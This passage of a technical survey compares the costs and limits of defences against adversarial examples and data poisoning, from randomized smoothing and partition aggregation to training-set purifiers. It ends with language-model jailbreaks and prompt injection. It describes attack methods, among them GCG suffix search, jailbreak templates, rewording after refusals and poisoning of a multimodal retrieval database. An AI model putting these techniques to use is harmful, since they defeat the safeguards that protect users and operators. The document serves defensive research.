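| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

With 90% agreement, the radius cannot exceed 0.64, however many copies the defender uses. With full agreement, the radius keeps growing without limit as copies are added, but going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 takes ten times as much computing time and increases the radius by only 19%. More noise also gives a larger radius, but it lowers accuracy instead of adding computing time. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy with $\sigma$ at 0.25 and 44% with $\sigma$ at 1.

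Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds per image with a ResNet-50. Certifying a million images would cost about $6,100 on a graphics card that rents for 20 cents an hour. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that tens or hundreds of thousands of copies are still typical.

A service that needs only the answer can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, or about $8 per million images, and had 65% accuracy. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions by making the vote close.

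Computing a radius tells the user how large a perturbation the guarantee covers for a particular image, but it doesn't make the smoothed classifier more robust. A buyer could therefore certify a few hundred test images once to learn the certified accuracy, then use the cheaper procedure for live queries. Certifying 500 images, as Cohen and colleagues did, takes about 15 hours and costs $3. Each live query still takes 100 passes instead of one.

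### Denoising before the vote

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoids this training by using a public diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labels it. It uses a single denoising step, whereas purifiers without a certificate use dozens or hundreds. Extra steps made the images sharper but added details that were not in the original, and the classifier made more mistakes.

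These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

Some of the gain comes from a much stronger classifier trained on additional data. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of smoothing after the denoising and reached 53.0% at radius 1.5, compared with 38.1% for Carlini and colleagues.

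"Free" refers to training. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each ImageNet image and 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 image. They report that one pass on ImageNet takes 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, one certificate would take more than four hours on an A100. But the 1.5 seconds is probably for a whole batch, since Nguyen and colleagues' timings for DiffPure imply about 0.04 seconds per denoising step on a newer chip. A certificate would then take about eight minutes and cost about 39 cents at $3 an hour, which is still $390,000 per million images.

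### Cheaper certificates

*RRISE* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the number of samples: stopping once the estimate of the radius is stable, using fewer copies for easy images, or reusing results from a related classifier. All still need repeated passes for each query. Three methods from 2026 reduce the computation further, each with a different trade-off.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation per query but gives a weaker guarantee. It runs the full procedure on a few hundred typical images and uses the results to set a threshold for a quick check on each new image. The check uses one noisy copy of the image and choosing the label uses another 50, so a query takes 51 passes through the model instead of 2,000. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5% at radius 0.14, and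 from 47.6% to 28.0% at radius 0.5.

The new guarantee is that, averaged over many inputs, the check should approve no more than 5% that an attacker has turned into errors. It holds for the worst change to each image, but only if the original images are typical of the service's traffic. An attacker who can choose the starting image could look for ones that the check gets wrong. The method therefore suits auditing large datasets better than checking identities. Zargarbashi and colleagues also offer a version that runs the full procedure whenever the quick check rejects an image, but it takes 829 passes on average, a reduction of only 2.4 times.

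Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy passes with a formula that approximates how noise would affect the classifier's output. They report efficiency gains of nearly ten times, and of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. They argue that the guarantee survives, but their confidence bound covers only random sampling from the approximation, not the gap between the approximation and the real network. The formula also assumes that the noise is small, but smoothing uses noise far larger than any change it protects against. The method may therefore not suit a buyer who needs a proof.

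The third approach avoids sampling by building a network whose output can't change quickly. If moving the input by a distance $d$ changes a two-class model's score by at most $Kd$, and the score is $m$ away from the decision boundary, no change to the input smaller than $m/K$ can alter the answer. One ordinary pass through the network gives this radius, with no randomness. But multiplying the limits for all the layers usually gives a $K$ too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that preserve distances, so that $K$ stays at 1, and introduces a way to train such networks with one to two billion parameters.

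According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, the largest LipNeXt has 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14, compared with 35.0% for an earlier network of this type and 56.1% for their own smoothed ResNet-50 with 2,000 copies. LipNeXt would probably need about 25 times less computation than the smoothed ResNet-50, rather than 2,000 times less, because it has about 80 times as many parameters.

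### Voting against poisoned data

Voting among models can also protect against poisoned training data if each poisoned example can influence only one model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ slices, trains a separate model on each and returns the most common answer. A fixed function assigns each example to a slice based only on its content, so adding an example can't move any of the others.

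Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 33 for "labrador", 12 for "otter" and 5 for other animals. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one labrador vote into an otter vote and narrows the gap by two. After ten, the vote is 23 to 22 and the answer is still "labrador". In general, the number of examples an attacker can add or remove without changing the answer is half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. The gap between $k$ models' votes is at most $k$, so this number can never exceed $k/2$.

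Training costs about the same as for one model, because each of the $k$ models learns from only one $k$th of the data. Every query, however, has to go through all $k$ models. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced both costs by making each model narrower. They used ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 pixels square:

| Models | Total training time | Time for 50,000 queries | Clean accuracy | Most poisons a guarantee could cover |
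|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 52.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 32.1% | 2 |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 18.3% | 8 |

The computing is affordable, but the errors caused by lower accuracy usually cost too much. If a wrong answer costs one cent, going from one model to 16 adds $3,400 in errors per million queries. A buyer can estimate the loss of accuracy by first training a single model on one $k$th of the data, which took Wang and Feizi about 11 minutes for 16 slices. The full vote will be somewhat more accurate than that model.

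On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's defence had 70.2% clean accuracy with 50 models. For half the test images, it guaranteed the correct answer if an attacker added or removed at most nine training images, or 0.018% of the training set. Altering an image counts as one removal and one addition, so this guarantee covers only four altered images, while attacks in the literature often alter 500. With 250 models, clean accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee covered only five added or removed images, because weaker models agree less often.

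The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 wrong labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one always flips the model's vote, and gets stronger guarantees from far fewer slices. So far the calculation works only for very wide networks.

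Defences against poisoned images may have little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve, and partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit when its models learn from as little data as possible. If the conjecture is right, better guarantees will have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

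The vote also gives some protection beyond what can be proven. When Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with 32 poisoned images, four times the maximum a guarantee could cover, a vote of 16 models cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 23%. With 384 images, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the examples used to teach a small language model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against one model and at most 3% against a vote of 20. Nobody had adapted the attack to the vote, so an adapted attack could succeed more often than it did in these tests.

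### Whether a small guarantee is worth having

Critics of certified defences object that the radii are too small to matter. Changing every number in a 224-by-224 photograph by one brightness level, as in the panda example, produces a change of size 1.5. DiffSmooth can guarantee the right answer against changes of that size on about half of ImageNet. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a change of size 12. With $\sigma$ at 1, proving a radius of 12 would take a unanimous vote of more than 10³³ noisy copies. No radius of this kind covers rotating or cropping the image either.

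Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a certificate shows only that nearby inputs get the same answer, not that the answer is right, so an adversarial example can have a certificate too. A model that always answered "labrador" would have a certificate for every image. They also warn that certificates help attackers by revealing where not to search, and advise showing them only to trusted users.

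The usual argument for certified defences is that defences without a proof keep getting broken. Corrected attacks reduced the robust accuracy of the purifiers CLIPure and MimicDiffusion from more than 90% to almost zero. A stronger attack can't lower the accuracy guaranteed by a valid certificate, so the 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 still holds.

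But some tested defences have held up against newer attacks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model was 46% accurate under the best attacks of 2017 and is 44% accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, where a budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a total (L2) change of up to 1.7, the best adversarially trained models now keep more than 70% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues could certify at most 36.4% accuracy at an L2 radius of 1, even after additional training. The record of broken defences is therefore a good reason to prefer a certificate to an untested purifier, but a weak reason to prefer one to adversarial training.

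## Cleaning a training set that may be poisoned

Partition aggregation has a proven guarantee, but it usually lowers accuracy a lot. Engineers who can't accept that loss usually clean the data instead. They can remove suspect images, add noise to mask the attacker's changes, or reconstruct every image before training the classifier. None of these methods has such a guarantee, but most of them reduce accuracy far less, and one cleaned dataset can be used to train any number of models.

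### Dropping images and adding noise

EPIc drops images from the training set, relying on the fact that only some poisoned images do any damage. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) took 500 images poisoned by gradient matching, the method behind the labrador-and-otter attack, and looked for the smallest subset that still made the attack work. When the victim trained a model from scratch, about 40 images (8%) were enough. The attacker could not bring the gradients of the others close enough to the desired gradient within the perturbation budget.

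Early in training, the gradients of those 40 images are unlike those of ordinary labrador images and unlike each other, because each poison starts near its own class and moves towards the attacker's target along a different path. To find them, EPIc repeatedly picks representative examples from each class and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative that has no other image assigned to it. Yang and colleagues found that dropping the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed more clean images than EPIc did and missed many of the effective poisons.

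The method has less of an advantage when the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing model. About 90% of the poisons are then effective, because the attacker has a much smaller gradient to match.

FrieNDs keeps every image and adds noise. A poisoned image works only if its gradient closely matches the attacker's target, and a small further change usually spoils the match. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, look for the largest change that leaves the model's answer alone:

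$$\epsilon_i = \underset{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\zeta}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon),\, f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2$$

The first term penalises noise that changes the model's prediction for image $x_i$, and the second rewards larger noise. The limit ζ is typically 16/255, twice the attacker's usual budget. FrieNDs trains the model normally for about five epochs, computes this "friendly" noise once for each image, and then trains on the altered images, adding a little fresh random noise at every step.

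### Rebuilding every image

JPEG compression works on training images as it does on queries, and takes negligible time. The generative alternatives are slower but can restore natural detail.

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, use two kinds of purifier. One is an energy-based model (EBM), a network that gives each image a single number, its energy, which is low for natural-looking images. Poisoned images have noticeably higher energy than clean ones, so the purifier moves each image downhill:

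$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau} = x_\tau - \Delta\tau\,\nabla_x G(x_\tau) + \sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\;\varepsilon_\tau$$

Here $G$ is the energy, $\Delta\tau$ is the step size and $\varepsilon_\tau$ is random noise. For the first few hundred steps the image stays near its starting point, so a picture of a horse that the attacker has nudged towards "dog" becomes a more typical picture of a horse. After a very large number of steps, it would become a natural image of anything. Bhat and colleagues stop after 150 steps, when the purified image is about as close to the clean original as to the poisoned copy.

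The other purifier is a diffusion model that adds noise and removes it in 75 steps, much as DiffPure does for queries. Bhat and colleagues trained it on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, so it can't create realistic images from nothing, but it restores damaged images better than a model trained on all the levels. In one test, classifiers trained on its output were 91.0% accurate, compared with 90.1% when the purifier was trained on all the levels.

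PureVQ-GAN purifies each image in one pass. Its encoder turns a 32-by-32-pixel image into a grid of 64 vectors, each of which is replaced with the nearest of 512 vectors in a learned codebook. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the replacements. During training, a second network learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp images. The 64 choices take up 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the original pixels, which leaves little room for a hidden pattern. Branch and colleagues say the method is more than 50 times faster than the kind of purifier PureGen uses, but they give no timings.

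PureGen adds nothing to the cost of a query, because the finished classifier receives ordinary images, whereas PureVQ-GAN also purifies every query.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Bhat and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. For gradient matching, they used 100 ready-made poisoned datasets, each aimed at one test image, and counted how many attacks succeeded. They also ran Narcissus on each of the ten classes. This backdoor attack overlays a faint pattern on correctly labelled images of one class, and its success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to that class once they carry the pattern.

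The table combines their detailed results with those of Branch and colleagues for PureVQ-GAN. Clean accuracy is from the Narcissus tests.

| Defence | Gradient matching success | Narcissus success, average | Narcissus success, worst class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 43.95% | 93.59% | 94.89% |
| EPIc | 10% | 27.31% | 84.71% | 82.20% |
| FrieNDs | 1% | 8.32% | 71.76% | 91.01% |
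| JPEG, quality 50 | 0% | 1.70% | 3.83% | 91.83% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 2% | 1.78% | 4.13% | 92.94% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 5% | 5.76% | 43.36% | 93.43% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 1.64% | 2.83% | 90.99% |
| PureGen, EBM | 1% | 1.39% | 2.50% | 92.92% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 1.64% | – | 94.61% |

JPEG at quality 75 performs about as well as the energy-based purifier. The small differences in the gradient-matching column mean very little, since a defence with a true failure rate of 3% would still have no failures in 100 attacks about 5% of the time.

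A defence's result on its worst class matters more than its average because the attacker chooses the class. FrieNDs does fairly well on average, but the backdoor for one class still worked 72% of the time. JPEG compression has a similar weakness at quality 85, even though it worked well at quality 75.

Shorter training removed most of these failures. When Bhat and colleagues trained for 80 epochs instead of 200, the worst class fell to 2.77% for FrieNDs and 5.13% for JPEG at quality 85, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. Training for fewer epochs also costs less, so it is worth trying before paying for a purifier. It isn't a defence by itself, because the undefended classifier's worst class was still 79%.

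PureVQ-GAN has the highest clean accuracy in the table, but that figure needs confirmation. Its clean accuracy was nearly two points lower, at 92.80%, in the gradient-matching tests, which used the same purifier, type of classifier and poison rate. The clean accuracies of the undefended classifier and the energy-based purifier each differ by less than 0.1 points between the table and those tests.

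### Where JPEG falls behind

CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied images. These are the results there, again with Narcissus at a 1% poison rate:

| Defence | Average success | Worst class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.06% | 90.79% | 86.32% |
| EPIc | 49.50% | 91.35% | 81.91% |
| FrieNDs | 11.17% | 82.21% | 77.53% |
| JPEG | 18.89% | 92.12% | 81.06% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 4.76% | 7.74% | 79.35% |
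| PureGen, EBM | 7.73% | 29.48% | 82.37% |

For at least one class, JPEG gave no protection. But to save computing, Bhat and colleagues reused the JPEG setting that had worked best on CIFAR-10, where it was already close to the point at which protection broke down. A lower JPEG quality might have stopped the attack, with some further loss of accuracy.

The right JPEG quality was also different for a pretrained classifier fine-tuned on a small CIFAR-10 dataset with 10% of its images poisoned. At quality 75, the worst class reached 86.39%, compared with 12.55% at quality 25 and 3.42% with the diffusion purifier. A buyer relying on JPEG should therefore poison a copy of their own data with a public attack and test several quality settings, which takes at least one training run per class for each setting.

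The purifiers' results on CINIC-10 may be inflated. Bhat and colleagues trained the purifiers on CIFAR-10, whose images also form part of CINIC-10. Unless the shared images were left out, the purifiers were trained on clean copies of some of the images they later cleaned. This probably affected accuracy more than protection. In a separate test, purifiers trained on flowers or faces still stopped nearly all the attacks on CIFAR-10, although accuracy fell a good deal with the diffusion purifier.

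A similar loss appeared on Tiny ImageNet, where the purifiers had been trained on a different set of photographs. Accuracy was 65.20% without a defence, 63.27% with the energy-based purifier and 50.50% with the diffusion purifier. If each wrong answer costs one cent, the diffusion purifier's errors cost almost $1,300 more per million queries than the energy-based purifier's.

The purifier's own training data doesn't have to be clean. Bhat and colleagues trained purifiers on images that all carried Narcissus patterns, and most worked about as well as before. The exception was the energy-based model trained on patterns of 16/255 and tested against attacks of the same strength, for which the average poison success rate rose from 8.73% to 17.73%.

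### Spreading the cost over several classifiers

Bhat and colleagues timed the defences on a TPU v3, one of Google's AI chips. Training one CIFAR-10 classifier without a defence took 3,690 seconds. Purifying the dataset added 923 seconds with the energy-based model or 4,181 with the diffusion model. Training took 11,502 seconds with FrieNDs and 3,650 with EPIc, which was slightly faster than no defence because it trains on fewer images.

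If $n$ classifiers share one purified dataset, each takes $3{,}690 + P/n$ seconds, where $P$ is the purification time:

| Method | 1 classifier | 10 classifiers | 100 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, or JPEG | 3,690 s | 3,690 s | 3,690 s |
| PureGen, EBM | 4,613 s | 3,782 s | 3,699 s |
| PureGen, diffusion | 7,871 s | 4,108 s | 3,732 s |
| FrieNDs, from scratch each time | 11,502 s | 11,502 s | 11,502 s |

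Purifying a training set with the diffusion model more than doubles the compute needed for a single classifier, but adds only 11% per classifier if ten are trained on the purified data. A team that tries several model sizes and training settings on the same data can easily reach ten. When new images arrive, only those need purifying, which takes about 0.02 seconds per image with the energy-based model and 0.08 with the diffusion model.

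The FrieNDs row probably overstates the time the method needs. Liu and colleagues found that friendly noise made with one type of network also protects other types, so an engineer could reuse it. If making the noise accounts for all of the extra 7,812 seconds, training ten classifiers with the same noise would take about 4,470 seconds each.

These times leave out training the purifier, which can take longer than any other step. The energy-based model trains for 150,000 steps, and each step runs 100 downhill moves on a batch of images. With batches of 32, that is 64 times as many moves as purifying CIFAR-10 once, or about 16 hours at the same speed. A company that had to train its own purifier would need to train eight classifiers before PureGen took less time than running FrieNDs from scratch. Using a public purifier, or one already trained for another dataset, avoids this extra training.

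CIFAR-10 is small, so purifying it costs only about $2 with the energy-based model and $9 with the diffusion model, if the chip rents for $8 an hour. The diffusion model also makes the classifier about two points less accurate, which at one cent per error costs $190 per million queries. The choice between the purifiers should therefore depend on accuracy and protection much more than on computing time. The same goes for JPEG, which saves $2 compared with the energy-based model but loses as much accuracy as the diffusion model.

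### Stronger poisoning

An attacker can poison more images, change each one more, or do both. Bhat and colleagues tried all three with Narcissus on CIFAR-10. They also tested a heavier treatment that alternates 10 energy-based steps with 50 diffusion steps, five times over. The table shows average poison success:

| Defence | 8/255, 10% poisoned | 16/255, 1% poisoned | 16/255, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
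| None | 96.27% | 83.63% | 99.35% |
| Best of EPIc, FrieNDs and JPEG | 16.95% | 11.85% | 71.28% |
| PureGen, EBM | 52.48% | 7.35% | 77.50% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 6.38% | 5.21% | 69.38% |
| PureGen, alternating | 3.75% | 4.95% | 53.79% |

The energy-based purifier is the better choice against weak attacks, but it fails when the poison rate rises to 10%. At that rate, every image in the attacked class carries the pattern, so a faint trace left in each image after purification is probably enough for the classifier to learn it.

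Alternating the purifiers helps most when 10% of the images are poisoned. With changes of 8/255, it lowers the attack's success rate on the worst class to 7.74%, from 16.29% with diffusion alone. When 1% of the images are changed by 16/255, the rate falls from 13.32% to 10.75%. If time grows in proportion to the number of steps, alternating takes about 14,200 seconds, more than three times as long as the standard diffusion purifier. Bhat and colleagues also had to search extensively for good settings.

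Even after this extra work, the strongest attack still succeeds 53.79% of the time on average and 81.09% for the worst class. Such an attack is easier to notice because, at a 10% poison rate, it lowers the undefended classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 94% to about 85%. In a ten-class dataset, accuracy would fall by roughly that much if the classifier stopped recognising images of one class unless they had the pattern. An engineer who checks accuracy for each class would probably notice the drop, and the check takes almost no effort.

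Purifying less can also give a better trade-off between accuracy and protection. Another version of PureGen ranks the images by energy and purifies only the highest-energy half. With 1% of images poisoned at 16/255, its clean accuracy was 90.52%, compared with 86.16% for the standard diffusion purifier, and average poison success was almost the same at 5.74%.

### Restoring data made unlearnable

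Availability poisoning usually alters every image, so a defender may have no clean examples to use. But because the poisoning lowers overall accuracy, the defender can train one ordinary classifier first and clean the data only if its accuracy is poor.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, clean such data with a network called D-VAE, which needs no clean images. It squeezes each image $x$ through a narrow bottleneck and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. The attacker's pattern mostly fails to get through, along with some fine detail, so it ends up in the difference $x-\hat{x}$. A second decoder, which knows the image's class, learns to predict the pattern $\hat{p}$ from that difference. The training loss for each image is

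$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert (x-\hat{x})-\hat{p}\rVert^2 + \lambda\max(\mathrm{KL},\,k)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards predicting what was lost. KL measures how much information passes through the bottleneck, and reducing it below $k$ brings no further reward.

The prediction works because availability poisoning teaches the model a false shortcut from pattern to label. The shortcut is easy to learn only if the patterns within a class are similar, so a small network can describe them.

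Yu and colleagues clean the training set in two stages. They train D-VAE with a very narrow bottleneck and subtract the patterns it predicts from the images. They then train it again with a wider bottleneck, subtract once more, and keep its reconstructions of the resulting images.

They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The times are for one classifier on an RTX 3090 graphics card:

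| Defence | Average accuracy after poisoning | Accuracy with unpoisoned data | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.69% | 94.57% | 16 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 74.68% | 85.17% | 229 minutes |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 82.64% | 85.47% | about 16 minutes |
| D-VAE | 90.01% | 93.29% | 41 minutes |

Training D-VAE twice accounts for 23 of the 41 minutes. At 20 cents an hour, D-VAE adds about 8 cents to the cost of an undefended classifier. Accuracy is seven points higher than with JPEG compression, which saves more than $700 per million queries if each error costs one cent. Training another classifier on the same data takes 16 minutes, whereas adversarial training takes 229 minutes every time. But D-VAE learns from the poisoned dataset itself, so it has to be retrained for each new dataset.

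Adversarial training's average accuracy is poor mostly because of one attack, which can change a single pixel in each image by any amount. This exceeds the limit on changes that adversarial training prepares for, and accuracy fell to 9.48%. Over the other seven attacks, adversarial training averages 84%, about the same as JPEG. The cost of adversarial training is a more serious drawback than its accuracy.

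D-VAE's advantage on larger images is less certain. On 100 classes from ImageNet, Yu and colleagues report an average of 75.00%, compared with 64.21% for the best simple compression. But for two of the four attacks, the figures for compression and adversarial training match the CIFAR-100 results to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other two attacks, D-VAE beats JPEG by only two to three points.

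When only part of a dataset is poisoned, D-VAE can also help find the poisoned images. With one attack on 20% of CIFAR-10, it flagged every poisoned image, but more than half of the images it flagged were clean. Removing all the flagged images would lose about 11,000 clean ones. Purifying them instead gave 93.20% accuracy, compared with 85.22% for JPEG compression.

Diffusion models can also purify poisoned images, but with less benefit. *ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender has a few clean images, equal to 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The defender trains a diffusion model on these for 250,000 steps, uses it to purify the poisoned images, then turns some of them grey and adds light noise to remove any remaining poison. Over nine attacks on a ResNet-18, accuracy averaged 83.69%, compared with 79.48% for JPEG compression. On ImageNet, over three attacks, it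 averaged 60.4% for ECLIPSE and 60.5% for JPEG, which needs no clean images or purifier.

Cleaning can make a classifier less accurate. One of the nine attacks, designed to defeat adversarial training, lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy only to 86.64% without cleaning, but to 77.20% after cleaning with ECLIPSE and 70.54% with JPEG compression.

### Money spent on the wrong attack

Purifiers remove small changes to pixels, but some poisons take other forms. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies the poisoning of a database of pictures and text that an AI model searches when it answers questions about an image. The database is not a training set, but the choice of defence is similar. The attacker adds five false entries for each question they want the model to get wrong.

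In the clean-label version of the attack, the picture and text appear to match, and invisible changes to the picture make the search find it. In the dirty-label version, the attacker copies the picture they expect the question to include and attaches false text.

Liu and colleagues used a diffusion model to purify all 335,135 pictures in one database, which took about 23 hours on four A100s, or about $276 at $3 an hour per chip. The clean-label attack's success rate fell from 88% to about 22%, but the dirty-label attack's fell only from 96% to 92%, because its copied pictures had no hidden changes to remove and the false text was still there. Without any attack, purification lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to 70%. At one cent per error, the additional errors cost $1,200 per million queries.

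A check that takes very little computation worked better against the dirty-label attack. Liu and colleagues computed a digital fingerprint of each picture and deleted exact duplicates, which left one false entry per question instead of five. The attack's success rate fell from 96% to 78% on the same database, and from 98% to 54% on another. An attacker could avoid this check by changing one pixel in each copy, so a better version would look for nearly identical pictures.

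A purifier would not correct the wrong labels on the stop signs in *BadNets*, so checking labels would be a better use of the money. Wang and colleagues also say that ECLIPSE works poorly against attacks that alter the whole image with no limit on the size of the change.

### Attackers who expect the cleaning

Nearly all of these results come from attacks designed for a victim who does not clean the data. Bhat and colleagues tested PureGen with existing attacks, including poisons that other researchers had already published. Branch and colleagues say that attackers "cannot bypass" PureVQ-GAN's codebook, but they did not test an attack designed to do so.

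Wang and colleagues designed an attack on ECLIPSE in which the attacker knows the structure of the diffusion model and the steps that follow it. Accuracy with ECLIPSE was 82.62%, about the same as against three older attacks that did not take the defence into account. This may be because the new attack was weak. It turned the diffusion model's network into a classifier and made poisons against that classifier, instead of computing gradients through the whole purification process. Similar substitutes have made purifiers for queries look much stronger than they were.

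Researchers had proposed adversarial training as a general defence against availability poisoning. In the ECLIPSE tests, it kept 82.46% accuracy against one early attack but only 60.80% against an attack designed to get past it.

Liu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack cannot break FrieNDs because the attacker would have to allow for too many combinations of random noise. But attackers of random purifiers solve the same problem by averaging over a modest number of samples. Averaging would take more computing for poisons, since the attacker also has to predict how training will go, but Liu and colleagues have shown only that the attack would take a lot of computing, not that it is impossible.

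Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about EPIc. They argue that a poison can still be detected, because its gradient has to become isolated for it to be effective. An attacker might avoid this by starting from several near-identical photographs, whose gradients would be more likely to stay together.

A defender cleaning a training set has an advantage over one protecting a live service, because the attacker has to finish the poisoned images before training begins and can't keep submitting new versions until one works. The attacker often doesn't know which purifier or classifier the victim will use, and the defender can even choose the cleaning method after collecting the data. The advantage is smaller if attackers prepare for several methods at once, as Shin and Song did with JPEG quality levels.

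## Protecting a language model

An attacker who poisons training data gets one attempt, but someone attacking a public chatbot can send a message, read the reply and try again. The attacker is usually looking for a jailbreak, a message that gets the model to give help it would normally refuse. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while doing a task for someone else.

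### What changes when the input is text

The defender of an image classifier can plan for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Text has no natural perturbation budget, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a completely rewritten message can still make the same request. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a developer can use a safety policy to judge whether a particular message asks for something forbidden, but not to search efficiently through all the messages that do. Developers therefore train against known attacks while attackers look for new ones.

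Adversarial training also takes far more computation for text than for images. An attack can shift every pixel of an image slightly in the direction of the gradient, but it can't change a word by a small amount. A common gradient-based attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a short string of text to the message. At each step, it uses the gradient to choose possible replacements for parts of the string, then tests 128 of them to find the best. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts one such step as about 131 forward passes. A 64-step attack on one training message therefore takes about 8,400 forward passes, while ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on an image take 20. Some newer methods save computation by altering the numbers inside the model instead of the words.

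Other attacks need no gradients and work through an ordinary customer account. Some wrap the request in a stock template, and others use a second language model to reword the request after each refusal. A chatbot's output is usually partly random, so an attacker can also get a different answer by sending the same message again, as with a random purifier.

### Attack compute against training compute

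In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers and defenders each gain from more computation. They used two families of open models, Pythia (ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (from 0.5 billion to 14 billion).

Most of the models were turned into classifiers, because a wrong label is easier to recognise than a harmful answer. The six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and finding the longer of two words. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chatbots had to refuse harmful requests, and another model judged their answers. The attacks added text to the end of the input, using GCG, BEAST (which needs no gradients) or random text.

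Making a model larger did not reliably protect it. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, going from 124 million parameters to 6.7 billion made the attack more successful. Larger chatbots did refuse more reliably under attack, probably because they had already received safety training.

Attackers benefited much more predictably from additional computation. If $\rho$ is the chance that an attack succeeds and $\kappa$ is the compute spent on it, the results roughly follow

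$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

The left side is the odds of success, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. If $a$ were 1, doubling the compute would double the odds, raising a 1% chance of success to about 2% and a 50% chance to 67%. In most of the tests, $a$ was slightly smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker a little less.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They increased the attacks from 8 steps to 64 during training. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from more than 90% to less than 20% within five rounds. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 lose about eight points of clean accuracy on average.

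The adversarial training took very little compute compared with building the model. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of that compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. At the prices assumed earlier for the record CIFAR-10 classifier, attacking the largest Pythia model would cost roughly ten cents per email, and defending it would cost roughly one dollar in total.

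### How to read a slope below 1

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues found how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales, where a straight line means

$$A = kD^{s}$$

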